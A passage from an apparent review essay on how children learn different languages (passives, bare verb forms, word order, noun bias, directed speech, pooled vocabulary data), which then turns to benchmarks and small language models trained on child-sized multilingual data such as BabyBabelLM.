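English-speaking children may also know more than their everyday speech suggests. In *Abstract sentence representations in 3-year-olds*, Bencini and Valian (2008) had children describe pictures after hearing passive sentences, active sentences, or neither. By strict scoring, the 18 children who heard passives produced 11 passives of their own, the 18 who heard actives produced two, and the 12 who heard neither produced none. A few examples would hardly have been enough to teach the construction, so some of these three-year-olds probably knew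 it already and seldom had a reason to use it.

Crawford (2012), in *Developmental Perspectives on the Acquisition of the Passive*, raises a more serious problem for the frequency explanation. Among four- to six-year-olds, Sesotho speakers did no better than English speakers on any type of passive, despite hearing ten times as many passives. Crawford also rejects maturation, because English-speaking children of that age accepted passives with a purpose phrase, such as "The window was opened to let the cat out", where "opened" can't be an adjective because a purpose implies a doer. Crawford suggests that children have difficulty with particular verbs, whose meaning has to shift before they can form a passive.

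Research on English gives some support to the idea that when children understand the passive depends on the verb. Nguyen and Pearl (2021) combined earlier studies and found that the age at which English-speaking children understand a verb's passive is closely related to seven features of the verb's meaning. Any single age given for understanding "the passive" therefore depends on which verbs the researchers tested.

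The children Demuth studied were three and those Crawford studied were four to six, so Sesotho-speaking children could have had an early lead that disappeared by the age Crawford tested. Neither researcher gave three-year-olds in both countries the same test. The evidence that Sesotho-speaking children use passives early is good, but it is much less clear that they understand them earlier than English-speaking children do.

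The passive therefore only partly supports Blasi and colleagues' argument. English influenced the research, since a theory about children's minds in general was based on the confusion between passives and adjectives. It is harder to show that researchers over-generalised from English, because the late age given for learning the passive may have been partly wrong even for English.

If a test ranked its items by when English-speaking children get them right, passives would come near the end. Sesotho-speaking children might get them right much sooner, and a model that learned Sesotho passives early would lose points for behaving like those children. Crawford's results suggest that the English ranking could still work for older children. Test designers would have to try the items on Sesotho speakers of several ages to check this.

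### Bare verb forms

English-speaking two-year-olds often say "he eat" instead of "he eats". Young speakers of Dutch and German similarly use an infinitive where an adult would use a verb with a personal ending. Wexler called this the optional infinitive stage and attributed it to an immature grammar in which marking tense is not yet obligatory.

*Comparing Different Models of the Development of Verb Inflection* examined two Spanish-speaking children, recorded between the ages of two and two and a half, who seldom used the wrong present-tense ending. Their few errors were concentrated on rare endings and rare verbs. This suggests that they were still learning verb endings piece by piece, though two children are a tiny sample.

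Wexler's later theory attributes the difference to grammar, holding that children largely skip the stage if their language lets speakers drop the subject, as Spanish does. A rival explanation relies on what children hear. Freudenthal, Pine and colleagues (2015), in *Simulating the cross-linguistic pattern of Optional Infinitive errors*, treat "he eat" as a piece of a longer sentence such as "Can he eat?" Their computer model, which learns from the beginnings and ends of sentences, reproduced the high rates of such errors in English, Dutch and German and the low rate in Spanish.

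Evidence from Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, offers some further support for learning from input. Kidd and Garcia cite work by Asifa Sultana suggesting that the supposed infinitives in English and its relatives could be "near-misses", meaning forms that the grammar allows but that don't fit the sentence. On this view, children who say "he eat" are using the verb form from "they eat" in the wrong place. This doesn't rule out Wexler's explanation, since a child with an immature grammar could also choose a form that exists.

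Pye (2002), in *The Acquisition of Mayan Morphosyntax*, found that Wexler's theory did not predict how children use agreement markers in K'iche'. A theory based on rhythm did better because it could explain why children cut verbs at syllable boundaries, even when this splits a meaningful part of the word. Children learning K'iche' may therefore shorten verbs more because of how they sound than because of tense.

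Grammar tests often use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one ungrammatical, such as "he eats" and "he eat". In English, that pair would separate younger children from older ones. A Spanish pair with *come* ("eats") and *comer* ("to eat") would probably be easy for nearly everyone old enough to take the test. The rarer Spanish endings would measure progress better, but a designer who started from the list of children's errors in English would have no reason to include them.

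Wexler's theory grew out of a pattern in a few related languages, which fits Blasi and colleagues' point about steering. But it is a poor example of simple over-generalising, because it came to include an explanation of why languages like Spanish differ.

### The first noun as the doer

In most English sentences with two nouns, the doer comes first, and children learn early to expect this. Demuth and colleagues cite evidence that they do so from 21 months of age. They saw the same expectation in the Lesotho picture task, where three-year-olds tended to settle on the first person named as the doer before they had heard the verb. However, Sesotho has the same basic word order as English, so this result gives little evidence about whether the expectation is universal.

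Tagalog, spoken in the Philippines, is a better test. The verb normally comes first, and its form shows which role the noun marked with *ang* plays. In the "agent voice" that noun is the doer, and in the "patient voice" it is the one acted on. The two nouns can follow the verb in either order, and a listener who knows the system doesn't need to guess their roles from that order.

Garcia, Roeser and Höhle (2020), in *Children's online use of word order and morphosyntactic markers in Tagalog thematic role assignment*, tested five-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults. Participants heard a sentence and chose between two pictures of the same action with the roles reversed, while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Sentences with the doer first were easier overall, but the advantage depended on the voice of the verb. While hearing the first noun, seven-year-olds looked more at the correct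 picture if that noun was the doer, but this difference had disappeared by the second noun.

The researchers attribute the preference to frequency, since their 2019 study found that adults speaking Tagalog to children usually put the doer before the one acted on. This is plausible, but data from Tagalog can't fully separate a learned expectation from an inborn one, because both would lead children to the same choice. A language in which the doer usually comes last would be more informative, but such languages are rare.

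Pye (1990) questions a related assumption, that children first identify the subject of a sentence by looking for the doer. In ergative languages, including K'iche', the grammar treats the boy in "The boy runs" differently from the boy in "The boy hits the ball", so looking for doers would not lead a child directly to a single category of subject.

The English expectation therefore holds in Tagalog, but more weakly. Blasi and colleagues are right that fixed word order is a peculiarity researchers should not assume in other languages, but the children's habit was not purely a product of English.

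A Tagalog version of "The horse chases the dog" could use the agent voice or the patient voice and name either animal first, and those four versions would not be equally hard. In the 2019 study, when the one acted on came first, children had more trouble with the agent voice than with the patient voice. A translator who put the dog first in the agent voice could make an easy item difficult without changing the pictures.

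### Nouns before verbs

Young English-speaking children know many more nouns than verbs. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1982 that this should be true in any language, because a ball or a dog is easier to pick out of a scene than an action. Verbs also divide up events differently across languages, so a child has to learn which parts of an event each verb includes.

Mandarin helps children learn verbs more than English does, because speakers can leave out nouns when the meaning is clear and verbs don't change form to agree with a subject. For *Nouns Are Not Always Learned Before Verbs* (1996), the psychologist Twila Tardif recorded ten Mandarin-speaking toddlers at home in Beijing and found that nouns did not generally outnumber verbs in their speech.

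In *Putting the "Noun Bias" in Context*, Tardif, Gelman and Xu (1999) compared 24 Mandarin-speaking and 24 English-speaking toddlers, aged 20 months on average. They recorded the children with their mothers in the same three situations and also collected vocabulary questionnaires. On every measure, the Mandarin-speaking children had relatively fewer nouns and more verbs than the English-speaking children. Mandarin-speaking mothers also used relatively more verbs than English-speaking mothers.

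The activity also mattered. Nouns dominated in both languages when mothers and children looked at books together, but not when they played with toys. A researcher who recorded only book reading could have concluded that the noun advantage was universal. The results support a difference between the two languages in the proportion of nouns to verbs, which is a weaker claim than that Mandarin-speaking children learn verbs first. Pooled questionnaire data from many languages also show a noun advantage in most of those languages.

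Gentner's point about verb meanings still partly holds. The Mayan language Tseltal has different verbs for eating meat, soft food and crunchy food. A child who knows one of these verbs has learned something about the food as well as the action, so counting the verb as equivalent to English "eat" would be misleading.

An English-based vocabulary test would start with easy nouns and put verbs later, but Mandarin-speaking children might find some of the later items easier than the earlier ones. If the tester stopped after several wrong answers in a row, as testers often do, those children would never reach the verbs they knew. Pictures add to the problem because a still drawing shows a ball more clearly than it shows helping or giving, as the errors of the Sesotho-speaking adults suggest.

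### Danish compared with Norwegian

Studies of languages with similar grammar may still find different results. Danish and Norwegian share much of their vocabulary and grammar, and children in Denmark and Norway grow up in broadly similar conditions. Kidd and Garcia see value in comparing the Scandinavian languages because these languages are well described and researchers have already studied how children learn them. Foushee and Casillas (2022), in *What 'diversity' means depends on your perspective*, call this kind of approach targeted sampling. However, two communities chosen for one difference may be of little use for answering another question.

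In *Early vocabulary development in Danish and other languages* (2008), Bleses, Vach and colleagues compared Danish vocabulary questionnaires with 17 similar studies. Vocabulary growth followed much the same course in Danish as elsewhere, but from the age of one, Danish children understood the fewest words. In an article for *The Conversation* (2021), Morten Christiansen and Fabio Trecca report that Danish children know 30% fewer words at 15 months than Norwegian children and take nearly two years longer to learn the past tense.

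The proposed cause is that Danish speakers weaken many consonants until they sound like vowels, which makes it harder to hear where a word begins or ends. The vocabulary comparison may be unreliable, however, because it depends on parents judging what a one-year-old understands, and the questionnaires differ between countries. Bleses and colleagues themselves call for more standardised reporting. The gap in learning the past tense is harder to attribute to parents' judgments, because researchers measured it by asking children to produce the forms.

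Blasi and colleagues contrast English with other languages, but closely related languages such as Danish and Norwegian can also differ. A test's English order of difficulty might hold in Danish, but the expected ages could still be wrong. Under Norwegian age norms, many ordinary Danish toddlers would look delayed. A text-based model would avoid much of the difficulty of spoken Danish, because written Danish puts spaces between words and spells out consonants that speakers barely pronounce.

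### Speech addressed to Tseltal-learning children

Some findings depend more on a child's home environment than on the grammar of the language. Studies of English-speaking children have linked the amount of speech adults address to them with faster language development. That link alone is not enough to conclude that children who receive little such speech will fall behind.

In *Early language experience in a Tseltal Mayan village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) analysed daylong recordings of ten children between two months and three years old. People spoke directly to these children for only about 3.6 minutes an hour, and this did not increase with age. But the children started to babble, say words and combine words at about the ages expected from Western research. This may be because speech to them came in bursts, at nearly four times the usual rate during the busiest moments. They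 may also have learned from the much larger amount of talk between other people.

Infants seem to learn something from speech they overhear. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that infants learning Tseltal recognised common words that they had mostly overheard. Blasi and colleagues likewise report no sign of delay among children in farming households in Mexico, Papua New Guinea and South Africa where adults speak to them much less.

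Speech addressed to the child may still matter. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012), in *Language input and acquisition in a Mayan village*, studied children learning Yucatec Maya, a language related to Tseltal. The variety of words that adults addressed to children at 24 months predicted the children's later vocabulary, while the variety they overheard did not. First words and first word combinations are coarse measures, because two children can reach them at the same age and have vocabularies of very different sizes. The Tseltal results therefore show that children can learn with little directed speech, but not that the amount makes no difference.

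How adults talk to children also varies. *Quiché Mayan speech to children* (Pye, 1986) describes whispering and dropped first syllables in K'iche', features missing from a standard list of the traits of child-directed speech. Foushee and Casillas discuss a comparison of infants aged 9 to 15 months in a Tseltal community and on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. Infants and adults in both places began to attend to the same thing together, but far more often on Rossel Island. When they did so in either community, the accompanying sounds and words mostly acknowledged the object. Western researchers would have expected them to name it.

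Many English-speaking children practise matching words to pictures in books at home, which may be one reason they find simple object names easiest. A child in a Tseltal village could know the word for "dog" and still fail the test item for it, because pointing at a drawing when a stranger asks is unfamiliar.

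## Patterns in pooled data from many languages

Researchers often choose to study a language like Sesotho or Tseltal because a finding from English might not hold there, so a list of such cases can make children's learning look more varied than it is. Pooling records of children learning many languages is a useful check because it lets researchers see which patterns recur.

### First words

The main source of pooled data is Wordbank, an open database of vocabulary questionnaires. Each language has its own word list, so researchers first match the lists. They treat English "dog", French *chien* and Spanish *perro* as names for the same concept, then compare the ages at which half of children know each word.

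*Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a chapter of the Wordbank book, lists the ten words that children say earliest in each of 15 languages. "Mommy" is on all 15 lists, "daddy" on 14 and an imitation of a dog's bark on 11. Words for grandparents, greetings and games such as peekaboo are also common. A few words appear on only one list, including "drawer", "motorcycle" and "cereal".

The chapter's wider comparison covers 335 words, each on the questionnaires of at least eight languages. Languages agree most closely on the order in which children learn the first few words, and the agreement falls as later words are added. The chapter's explanation is that babies everywhere need to talk about the same people and routines, while the particular language and culture matter more for later words.

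Closely related languages, such as Danish and Norwegian, have more similar orders. The more the spellings of two languages' words differed, the less their orders agreed (a correlation of −0.57). The correlation was weaker (−0.29) when the researchers compared sounds instead of spellings. People who speak related languages also tend to raise children in similar ways, so the languages themselves may not be the cause.

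Another chapter, *Vocabulary Composition*, compares categories of words. Sounds, games and routines, and body parts take up a disproportionate share of early vocabularies in most languages, much as they do in English. Animals, food, clothing and vehicles vary more across cultures. These categories are attractive for picture tests because they are easy to draw.

Frank's three-language analysis and the Danish questionnaires suggest that vocabulary also grows in a similar way across languages, though individual children differ greatly in how fast they learn.

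### Why children learn some words before others

Two languages could have different early words even if children learn those words early for the same reasons. A child in one country might learn "bread" first and a child in another might learn "rice" first, in both cases because adults say the word often.

Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages*, looked for such reasons in ten languages. They used questionnaires on more than 32,000 children, covering about 400 words per language. They used CHILDES transcripts in each language to measure how often adults say each word, how long the sentences containing it are, and how often it appears alone or at the end of a sentence. They also used English-speaking adults' ratings of how concrete each word is, how strongly it brings babies to mind, and how pleasant or exciting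 it is. They then estimated, separately for each language, how well each property predicted whether children knew a word.

Word frequency was the strongest overall predictor of which words children knew. Children were also more likely to know words that were short, concrete or associated with babies, and words that adults used in short sentences. Every property except the ratings for pleasantness and excitement had an effect in the same direction in at least 17 of the 20 analyses (two for each of ten languages). Word length mattered much more for saying a word than for understanding it, probably because long words are hard to pronounce.

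The researchers then compared pairs of languages by correlating the strengths of these predictors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictors had the same relative importance in both languages. The average was 0.72 for words children say and 0.56 for words they understand. By word type, it was 0.68 for nouns, 0.54 for verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and only 0.29 for function words such as "the" and "in".

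All ten languages except Turkish were Indo-European, so the agreement might have come from their common ancestry. *Predicting ages of acquisition for children's early vocabulary across 27 languages* (Tan, Loukatou and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with 83,934 children and 27 languages and dialects, including Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Hungarian and Mandarin. The average correlation between languages was 0.85. The table gives the median strength of each predictor across the 27. A negative number means that children learn words earlier when the words have more of that property.

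| Property of the word | Median effect on age of acquisition | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in speech to children | −1.46 | yes |
| Concreteness | −1.14 | yes |
| Length of the sentences containing it | 0.68 | yes |
| Number of speech sounds | 0.37 | yes |
| Association with babies | −0.27 | yes |
| Number of meaningful parts | 0.16 | no |
| Number of grammatical features | 0.15 | no |
| Variety of its inflected forms | 0.15 | no |
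| Number of similar-sounding words | −0.08 | no |
| Variety of sentence patterns it occurs in | 0.03 | no |

The 0.85 correlation is based on only ten numbers per language, and two of them, for frequency and concreteness, are much larger than the rest. Any two languages in which these two properties matter most will therefore correlate strongly, even if they differ on the other eight. There is good evidence that frequency and concreteness matter in all these languages, but weaker evidence that the smaller effects are the same everywhere.

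The researchers were surprised that most of the grammatical properties had no reliable effect, given how much the grammars differ. One explanation they offer is that a caregiver may mark a word as known even if the child says it in a reduced or unusual form. For example, a Turkish toddler can get credit for a verb without knowing its endings.

One result suggested that grammar matters. In languages with more complex word forms, sentence length had less influence on when children learned verbs and adjectives. Children learning these languages may rely more on word endings and less on the rest of the sentence. But this was the only significant result among about 15 such tests, so it could be due to chance.

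### Day-long recordings from six continents

Bergelson and colleagues avoided the problem of matching words by counting sounds and utterances instead. They combined 18 existing collections of day-long recordings from 12 countries, more than 40,000 hours in total. A commercial system called LENA estimated who was speaking and when. They measured child speech as the number of speech-like sounds the child made per hour, including babbling but not crying or laughing, and adult talk as the number of clear adult utterances near the child per hour.

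The researchers used about a third of the typically developing monolingual children to choose their measures and hypotheses. They then registered their plan publicly and tested the hypotheses on the remaining 737 children.

Age had the largest effect: children made 66 more speech-like sounds an hour for each additional year. For every 100 additional adult utterances an hour, children made 27 more sounds, and this link grew stronger with age. Children with a language-related diagnosis or a risk factor such as premature birth made 20 fewer sounds an hour. The child's gender, the mother's education and growing up with more than one language made no significant difference.

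The study did not test whether languages differ. Its statistical model allowed the average level of child speech, and its link with adult talk, to vary between collections, but the researchers considered a detailed comparison of languages or cultures beyond the paper's scope. English was the main language in eight of the 18 collections, and only three came from rural communities. LENA was trained to recognise speakers using recordings of American children learning English. Its counts of child speech agreed with those of human listeners slightly less well for other languages than for English (median correlations of 0.71 and 0.785). The difference was not significant, but a comparison of so few collections could easily miss a modest one.

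The result for maternal education bears on a long argument about whether children from poorer families hear too little speech. An earlier commentary, *Language Matters*, defends the 30-million-word claim and maintains that the vital factor is good-quality speech addressed to the child, not speech the child overhears. LENA doesn't distinguish between the two. Bergelson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which families' social and economic status correlated at 0.34 with speech addressed to infants, but only at 0.09 with all the speech around them. Their result is therefore compatible with a difference in how much adults speak to children directly.

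The multilingual result is also limited. Only 70 children in the final analysis were multilingual. Coffey and colleagues note that most studies find multilingual children know fewer words in each of their languages, while results for their total vocabulary vary. A count of speech-like sounds combines all of a child's languages, so two groups could have the same count even if their vocabularies in any one language differ.

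The link with adult talk has several possible causes. Talk from adults may help children speak more, talkative children may draw more talk from adults, or relatives may share a tendency to talk. Software errors may also account for part of the link. Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues point out in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) that if a program mistakes some of a mother's speech for the child's, homes with talkative mothers will seem to have talkative children. Alejandrina Cristia worked on both this paper and the 1,001-child study.

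To show the scale of the problem, the researchers compared human labels with the output of LENA and another program, the Voice Type Classifier, on 6,638 clips of 15 seconds from English-language recordings. In the human labels, the amount of speech from the child wearing the recorder was unrelated to the amount from other children (a correlation of −0.01). The correlation was 0.07 in LENA's output and 0.39 in the Voice Type Classifier's. The researchers also built a statistical model of the programs' mistakes to correct for them, which helped but was not fully reliable.

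Bergelson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Voice Type Classifier on 11 of the 18 collections and found the same main results. A quirk of LENA is therefore unlikely to explain them, but both programs confuse speakers. We can't tell from the short clips how much this confusion matters over a whole day, because people who take turns may not both say much in the same 15 seconds, even in a talkative home. The age effect is less vulnerable to these errors because a child's age doesn't come from the software.

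Focusing on adults also leaves out part of what children hear. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, argues that theories of language development should include speech from other children, especially for societies where older children do much of the caretaking. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which infants paid more attention to surrounding speech from older children than from adults. The effect was similar in a Shipibo-Konibo community in the Peruvian Amazon and in urban Switzerland. When Bergelson and colleagues added other children's speech to their analysis, the link with adult talk did not change, but that check relied on the same kind of automatic labels.

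### One infant experiment in 67 laboratories

Researchers who combine existing data have to work with whatever methods each team used. The ManyBabies consortium instead has many laboratories run the same experiment. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the consortium's first ten years.

In the first project, 67 laboratories tested whether infants prefer infant-directed speech, the high-pitched, melodic style in which adults in most cultures talk to babies. Researchers infer these preferences from behaviour, such as how long a baby looks while each kind of speech plays. Overall, the infants preferred infant-directed speech to speech between adults. The size of the preference varied widely, and in a handful of laboratories infants preferred the adult style. In *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent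 Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024) compared the project with a meta-analysis and found evidence of the preference in both.

This confirmation is useful evidence because the method does not always confirm what researchers expect. The next three ManyBabies projects found either no effect or the opposite of the expected one. In one of them, 37 laboratories failed to confirm that infants prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them.

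Every laboratory in the first project played the same recordings, in North American English. Infants learning that variety showed a stronger preference than infants learning other languages. They may have responded more because the language was familiar, or because North American parents speak to babies in an especially exaggerated way. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single set of recordings, and follow-up studies are testing infants with speech in their own languages. The first project also included no African populations, and another follow-up is trying to correct this.

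The experiment is better at describing groups than individual infants, because the same infant may respond quite differently on another day. A follow-up study found no evidence that a stronger preference predicted a larger vocabulary later, but a real connection would be hard to detect with such an unreliable measure.

### The limits of pooling

Pooled studies favour languages that already have resources. The 27-language analysis included only languages with questionnaires, transcripts of speech to children, and software for analysing their grammar and pronunciation. Of the 27 languages and dialects, 18 are Indo-European, including three varieties of English. None is an indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa, the Americas or Australia. The researchers also left out children who heard more than one language.

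Matching words across questionnaires can remove some of the differences that researchers want to find. In Braginsky and colleagues' ten languages, 35% of the meanings appeared in only one language and 14% appeared in all ten. Tan, Loukatou and colleagues dropped words that had no counterpart elsewhere. Researchers who matched all the Tseltal verbs for eating to "eat", or dropped them, would lose the distinctions that make these verbs interesting.

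The questionnaires may also reflect English categories. Local experts adapt the American form to their own language and culture but keep its general structure. In both analyses, the researchers used headings such as "Animals" and "Action words" to decide which words to treat as nouns or verbs. The similar layout could make vocabularies in different languages look more alike than they are.

Using English ratings for every language probably exaggerates the differences between languages. If people in some country don't associate bottles with babies, the English rating for "bottle" will predict children's learning less well there, and that country's language will look more unusual than it is. The effect of concreteness is consistent across languages despite this distortion, which makes it more impressive.

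Parents may also share habits across languages. If parents everywhere fail to notice when a child understands "in" or "the", function words will seem to be learned late in every language. Braginsky and colleagues raise this possibility and call for laboratory experiments and direct observation to check their results.

Some measures give similar results across languages because they are too coarse to pick up the differences. Mothers in Lesotho and England could both report that their two-year-olds say a word for "carry", but their reports wouldn't show that the child in Lesotho also uses the verb in the passive. The similar vocabularies in Wordbank are therefore compatible with large differences in grammar.

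### What a benchmark could carry over

The pooled results are most useful for choosing vocabulary items. A test designer working in Turkish could rank nouns by how concrete they are and how often adults say them to children, and expect a rough order of difficulty before testing anyone. The frequencies would have to come from Turkish transcripts, which are scarce. Braginsky and colleagues had only 44,347 words of them, in which a word that adults use once every 10,000 words would appear about four times.

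Copying the English order of items is riskier. Children's earliest words are the most similar across languages, but many of them are hard to test with pictures. "Bye" and "peekaboo" are hard to draw, and every child's "mommy" looks different. Animals, food and clothing are easier to draw, but how early children learn these words varies more between languages.

A benchmark could also test whether frequent and concrete words are easier for a model, as they are for children. Designers could run this test separately in each language, without using the same words in all of them. It would work better for nouns than for function words, whose predictors are much less consistent across languages.

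The pooled data don't provide similar support for carrying over grammar items. They don't justify reusing age norms either, since two languages can have the same predictors even if children learn the words months earlier in one of them. The ManyBabies result is also a reason not to play the same English recordings to every group, even in a task that doesn't require children to understand the words.

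None of these sources can replace the answers that DevBench uses to compare response patterns. A questionnaire has no place for a parent to note that a child confuses lollipops with candy. LENA counts sounds without recognising words, and the ManyBabies experiment measured a preference, so it had no wrong answers. Researchers can learn which wrong picture a Turkish child would choose only by showing the pictures to Turkish children.

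## Language models trained on child-sized data in many languages

Researchers can choose every sentence a language model is trained on, but they cannot choose which language a child hears from birth. They can train identical models on different text, such as the same conversations in Turkish and English, and compare the results. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, call this approach "controlled rearing". If a model learns a grammar rule from about as many words as a child hears, the text held enough information for that kind of learner, though a child may learn the rule in some other way.

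A fair comparison of languages needs similar text in each language and tests of similar difficulty. Until 2025, the BabyLM Challenge supplied text and tests in English only.

### BabyBabelLM

Jumelet and colleagues released BabyBabelLM, a collection of training text and tests, in October 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They aimed to collect the equivalent of 100 million English words in each of 45 languages, 22 of them Indo-European. Only nine reached that size. Another 15 have the equivalent of 10 million words, and the remaining 21 the equivalent of 1 million.

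The collection starts with child-directed speech from CHILDES and adds conversations between adults, which children might overhear. It also includes schoolbooks, exams, children's books and encyclopedias, and subtitles of children's programmes. Where this was not enough, the team first added general film subtitles, excluding categories such as horror and crime, and then Wikipedia and other web text. They rejected AI-written stories and dialogues because such text is more uniform than human language.

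The mix differs greatly between languages. These shares come from the collection's word counts:

| Language | Words (millions) | Transcribed speech | School material | Children's books, wikis, news and subtitles | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.9 | 37% | 0% | 42% | 21% |
| Mandarin | 137.8 | 79% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Dutch | 109.9 | 3% | 17% | 17% | 63% |
| German | 107.9 | 8% | under 1% | 7% | 85% |
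| Persian | 98.5 | 0% | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| Japanese | 16.5 | 0% | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| Sesotho | 1.2 | 34% | 9% | 12% | 45% |
| Turkish | 0.7 | 37% | 0% | 2% | 61% |

The same label can cover very different text in different languages. The Mandarin speech includes transcripts of YouTube videos and podcasts, and only a small part of it can come from CHILDES. The Dutch school material includes final exams for pupils aged 15 to 18, partly because Dutch licensing laws make children's books hard to obtain. CHILDES has a fair amount of Japanese speech, but the team left it out because the transcripts are in Latin letters, so the Japanese data contains no speech.

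For 16 languages, including Turkish, Korean, Russian and Danish, nobody collected language-specific sources, so their data comes from general multilingual resources (CHILDES, two collections of children's stories, and children's wikis) plus padding. A language's tier therefore depends as much on who joined the project as on how much text exists. Russian, for example, is in the lowest tier, with only about 92,000 words of material suitable for children, although much more Russian children's literature exists.

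### How to compare amounts of text

Word counts understate the content of text in languages like Turkish. Byte counts depend partly on the script, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters.

The byte premium corrects for this. It is the storage a language needs to express a given content, relative to English, and researchers estimate it from texts that say the same thing in both languages. The calculation is:

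storage allowed in a language = storage of the equivalent English text × byte premium

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives Dutch a premium of 1.0516 and Chinese a premium of 0.9894 for the 2026 BabyLM Challenge, so 100 megabytes of English text count as equal to 105.16 megabytes of Dutch or 98.94 megabytes of Chinese. The Chinese amount is close to the English one because each Chinese character takes more storage than an English letter but replaces several letters.

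In BabyBabelLM, roughly 100 million English words take up 540 megabytes. To divide that budget equally among three languages, a team could use 180 megabytes of English, 189.3 of Dutch and 178.1 of Chinese.

The further a premium is from 1, the more it changes a text's adjusted size. Bulgarian, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet, has a premium of 1.812, so its 981 megabytes of text count as about the same amount of content as 539 megabytes of English. The Turkish premium is only 1.044, but the Turkish text's 665,068 words count as the equivalent of a million English words.

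The premium is an estimate that can change. Jumelet and colleagues used 0.936 for Chinese, which allows about 5% less text than the 2026 figure, a small difference compared with those in the table above. A more basic limitation is that equal content doesn't give every learner equal practice. Turkish verbs have so many forms that a model trained on the same stories in Turkish gets fewer examples of each form. This may be a real difficulty of learning Turkish, in which case researchers would not want to correct for it.

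### Scores on grammar and reasoning

Jumelet and colleagues trained one small model per language, all with the same design. Each model had 17.1 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and went through its training text ten times.

Their main grammar test was MultiBLiMP, a set of minimal pairs in many languages. Software makes the pairs from sentences that linguists have already analysed, by changing a word so that subject and verb no longer agree in number, person or gender. A model gets an item right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, and guessing gives 50%. The October 2025 release reports these scores:

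| English-equivalent words | Languages with a score | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7 | 71.3% (Persian) | 88.6% | 94.1% (French) |
| 10 million | 11 | 70.2% (Hebrew) | 81.5% | 100% (Swedish) |
| 1 million | 7 | 58.5% (Russian) | 68.9% | 82.0% (Danish) |

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the amount of text strongly affects the scores. The medians are consistent with this, but the tiers also contain different languages. Training several models on different amounts of the same language would better isolate the effect of text amount.

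The scores don't show which languages are easier to learn. The Danish and English models both scored 82.0%, though the Danish model was trained on about a hundredth as much data. Danish and Swedish verbs don't change form to agree with their subjects, so the test items in those languages presumably cover a few rarer kinds of agreement. Mandarin, Indonesian and Japanese have no MultiBLiMP score, so the comparison omits some of the languages least like English.

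The ranking also depends on the test, even for the same models. On MultiBLiMP, French scored higher than German, 94.1% to 88.6%. On CLAMS, which is also meant to test subject-verb agreement and uses sentence patterns written by linguists, German scored higher than French, 77.1% to 69.7%. English scored 82.0% on MultiBLiMP and 65.9% on CLAMS.

A model can also answer some items correctly without knowing the language. Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on English transcripts and tested it on the Spanish part of MultiBLiMP, where it chose the right sentence in 61% of pairs. They attribute scores like this to a link between sentence length and correctness. A model that scores 61% in Spanish may therefore have learned no Spanish grammar.

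On reasoning tasks, most models did little better than guessing. The models scored between 25.0% and 27.3% on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible of four continuations of a text, and between 45.6% and 52.2% on a task that involves choosing the right ending to a short story from two options. None of the models learned enough for these results to show whether one language's text teaches reasoning better than another's. Qwen3-0.6B, a larger general-purpose model, did clearly better on most such tasks, but it was trained on far more text.

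The models did better at identifying a text's topic after extra training on examples. The Mandarin model got 82.6% right, compared with about 14% for guessing. A model can identify a topic by recognising typical words, without understanding the sentence.

### Learning two languages at once

Jumelet and colleagues also trained seven bilingual models, each on English and one other language. Scores on MultiBLiMP hardly changed, while scores on several knowledge tasks rose. But each bilingual model was trained on twice as much text in total as a monolingual one, so the gains could have come from the extra text, whatever its language.

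Zeng and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They used AI models to write 100 million words of English dialogue between a parent and a child aged 2, 5, 10 or 15, and to translate it into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. They then trained some models on 50 million words of English, and others on the same amount of English plus 50 million words of a second language. Keeping the amount of English constant let them check whether the second language interfered with English.

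The bilingual models matched the English-only models on English grammar and word meanings, and came close to models trained on twice as much of the second language. Results differed little whether each parent or child kept to one language, as some parenting advice recommends, or used both. Models trained on sentences that mixed the two languages also learned both, though the mixed text was harder to predict.

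Because the dialogues were artificial, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with English transcripts from CHILDES and their machine translations into Spanish. The English-only model chose the grammatical English sentence in 72.1% of pairs and the bilingual model did so in 73.3%, a difference within the normal variation between training runs.

In another version, they replaced the Spanish with shuffled Spanish words, which did not harm the models' English either. Even random characters did little harm when the researchers kept the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. The result is less specific to bilingualism than it first appears, because these models could apparently keep English apart from almost anything else in the text.

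The study gives a reason to doubt that hearing two languages is confusing in itself, since two languages didn't confuse the models. If multilingual children know fewer words in each of their languages, this could be because they hear less of each one. The results don't rule out confusion in children, who have to separate two languages by ear, remember them and use them with other people.

Multilingual collections also trade off control against realism. Translating one set of dialogues keeps the content the same across languages, but the Spanish version describes what the English-speaking families were doing, perhaps in unnatural phrases. BabyBabelLM has more natural text, but its Dutch exams and English storybooks cover different topics. No collection yet combines matched content with natural speech in several languages.

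In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, Binyamin and Sulem (2026) used human-written text in English and French instead. They kept the total at about 2.5 million words, so their bilingual models trained on half as much of each language as the monolingual ones. They report large gains for French on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With Wikipedia as training text, the French score rose from 37.9% to 61.7% when English replaced half of the French.

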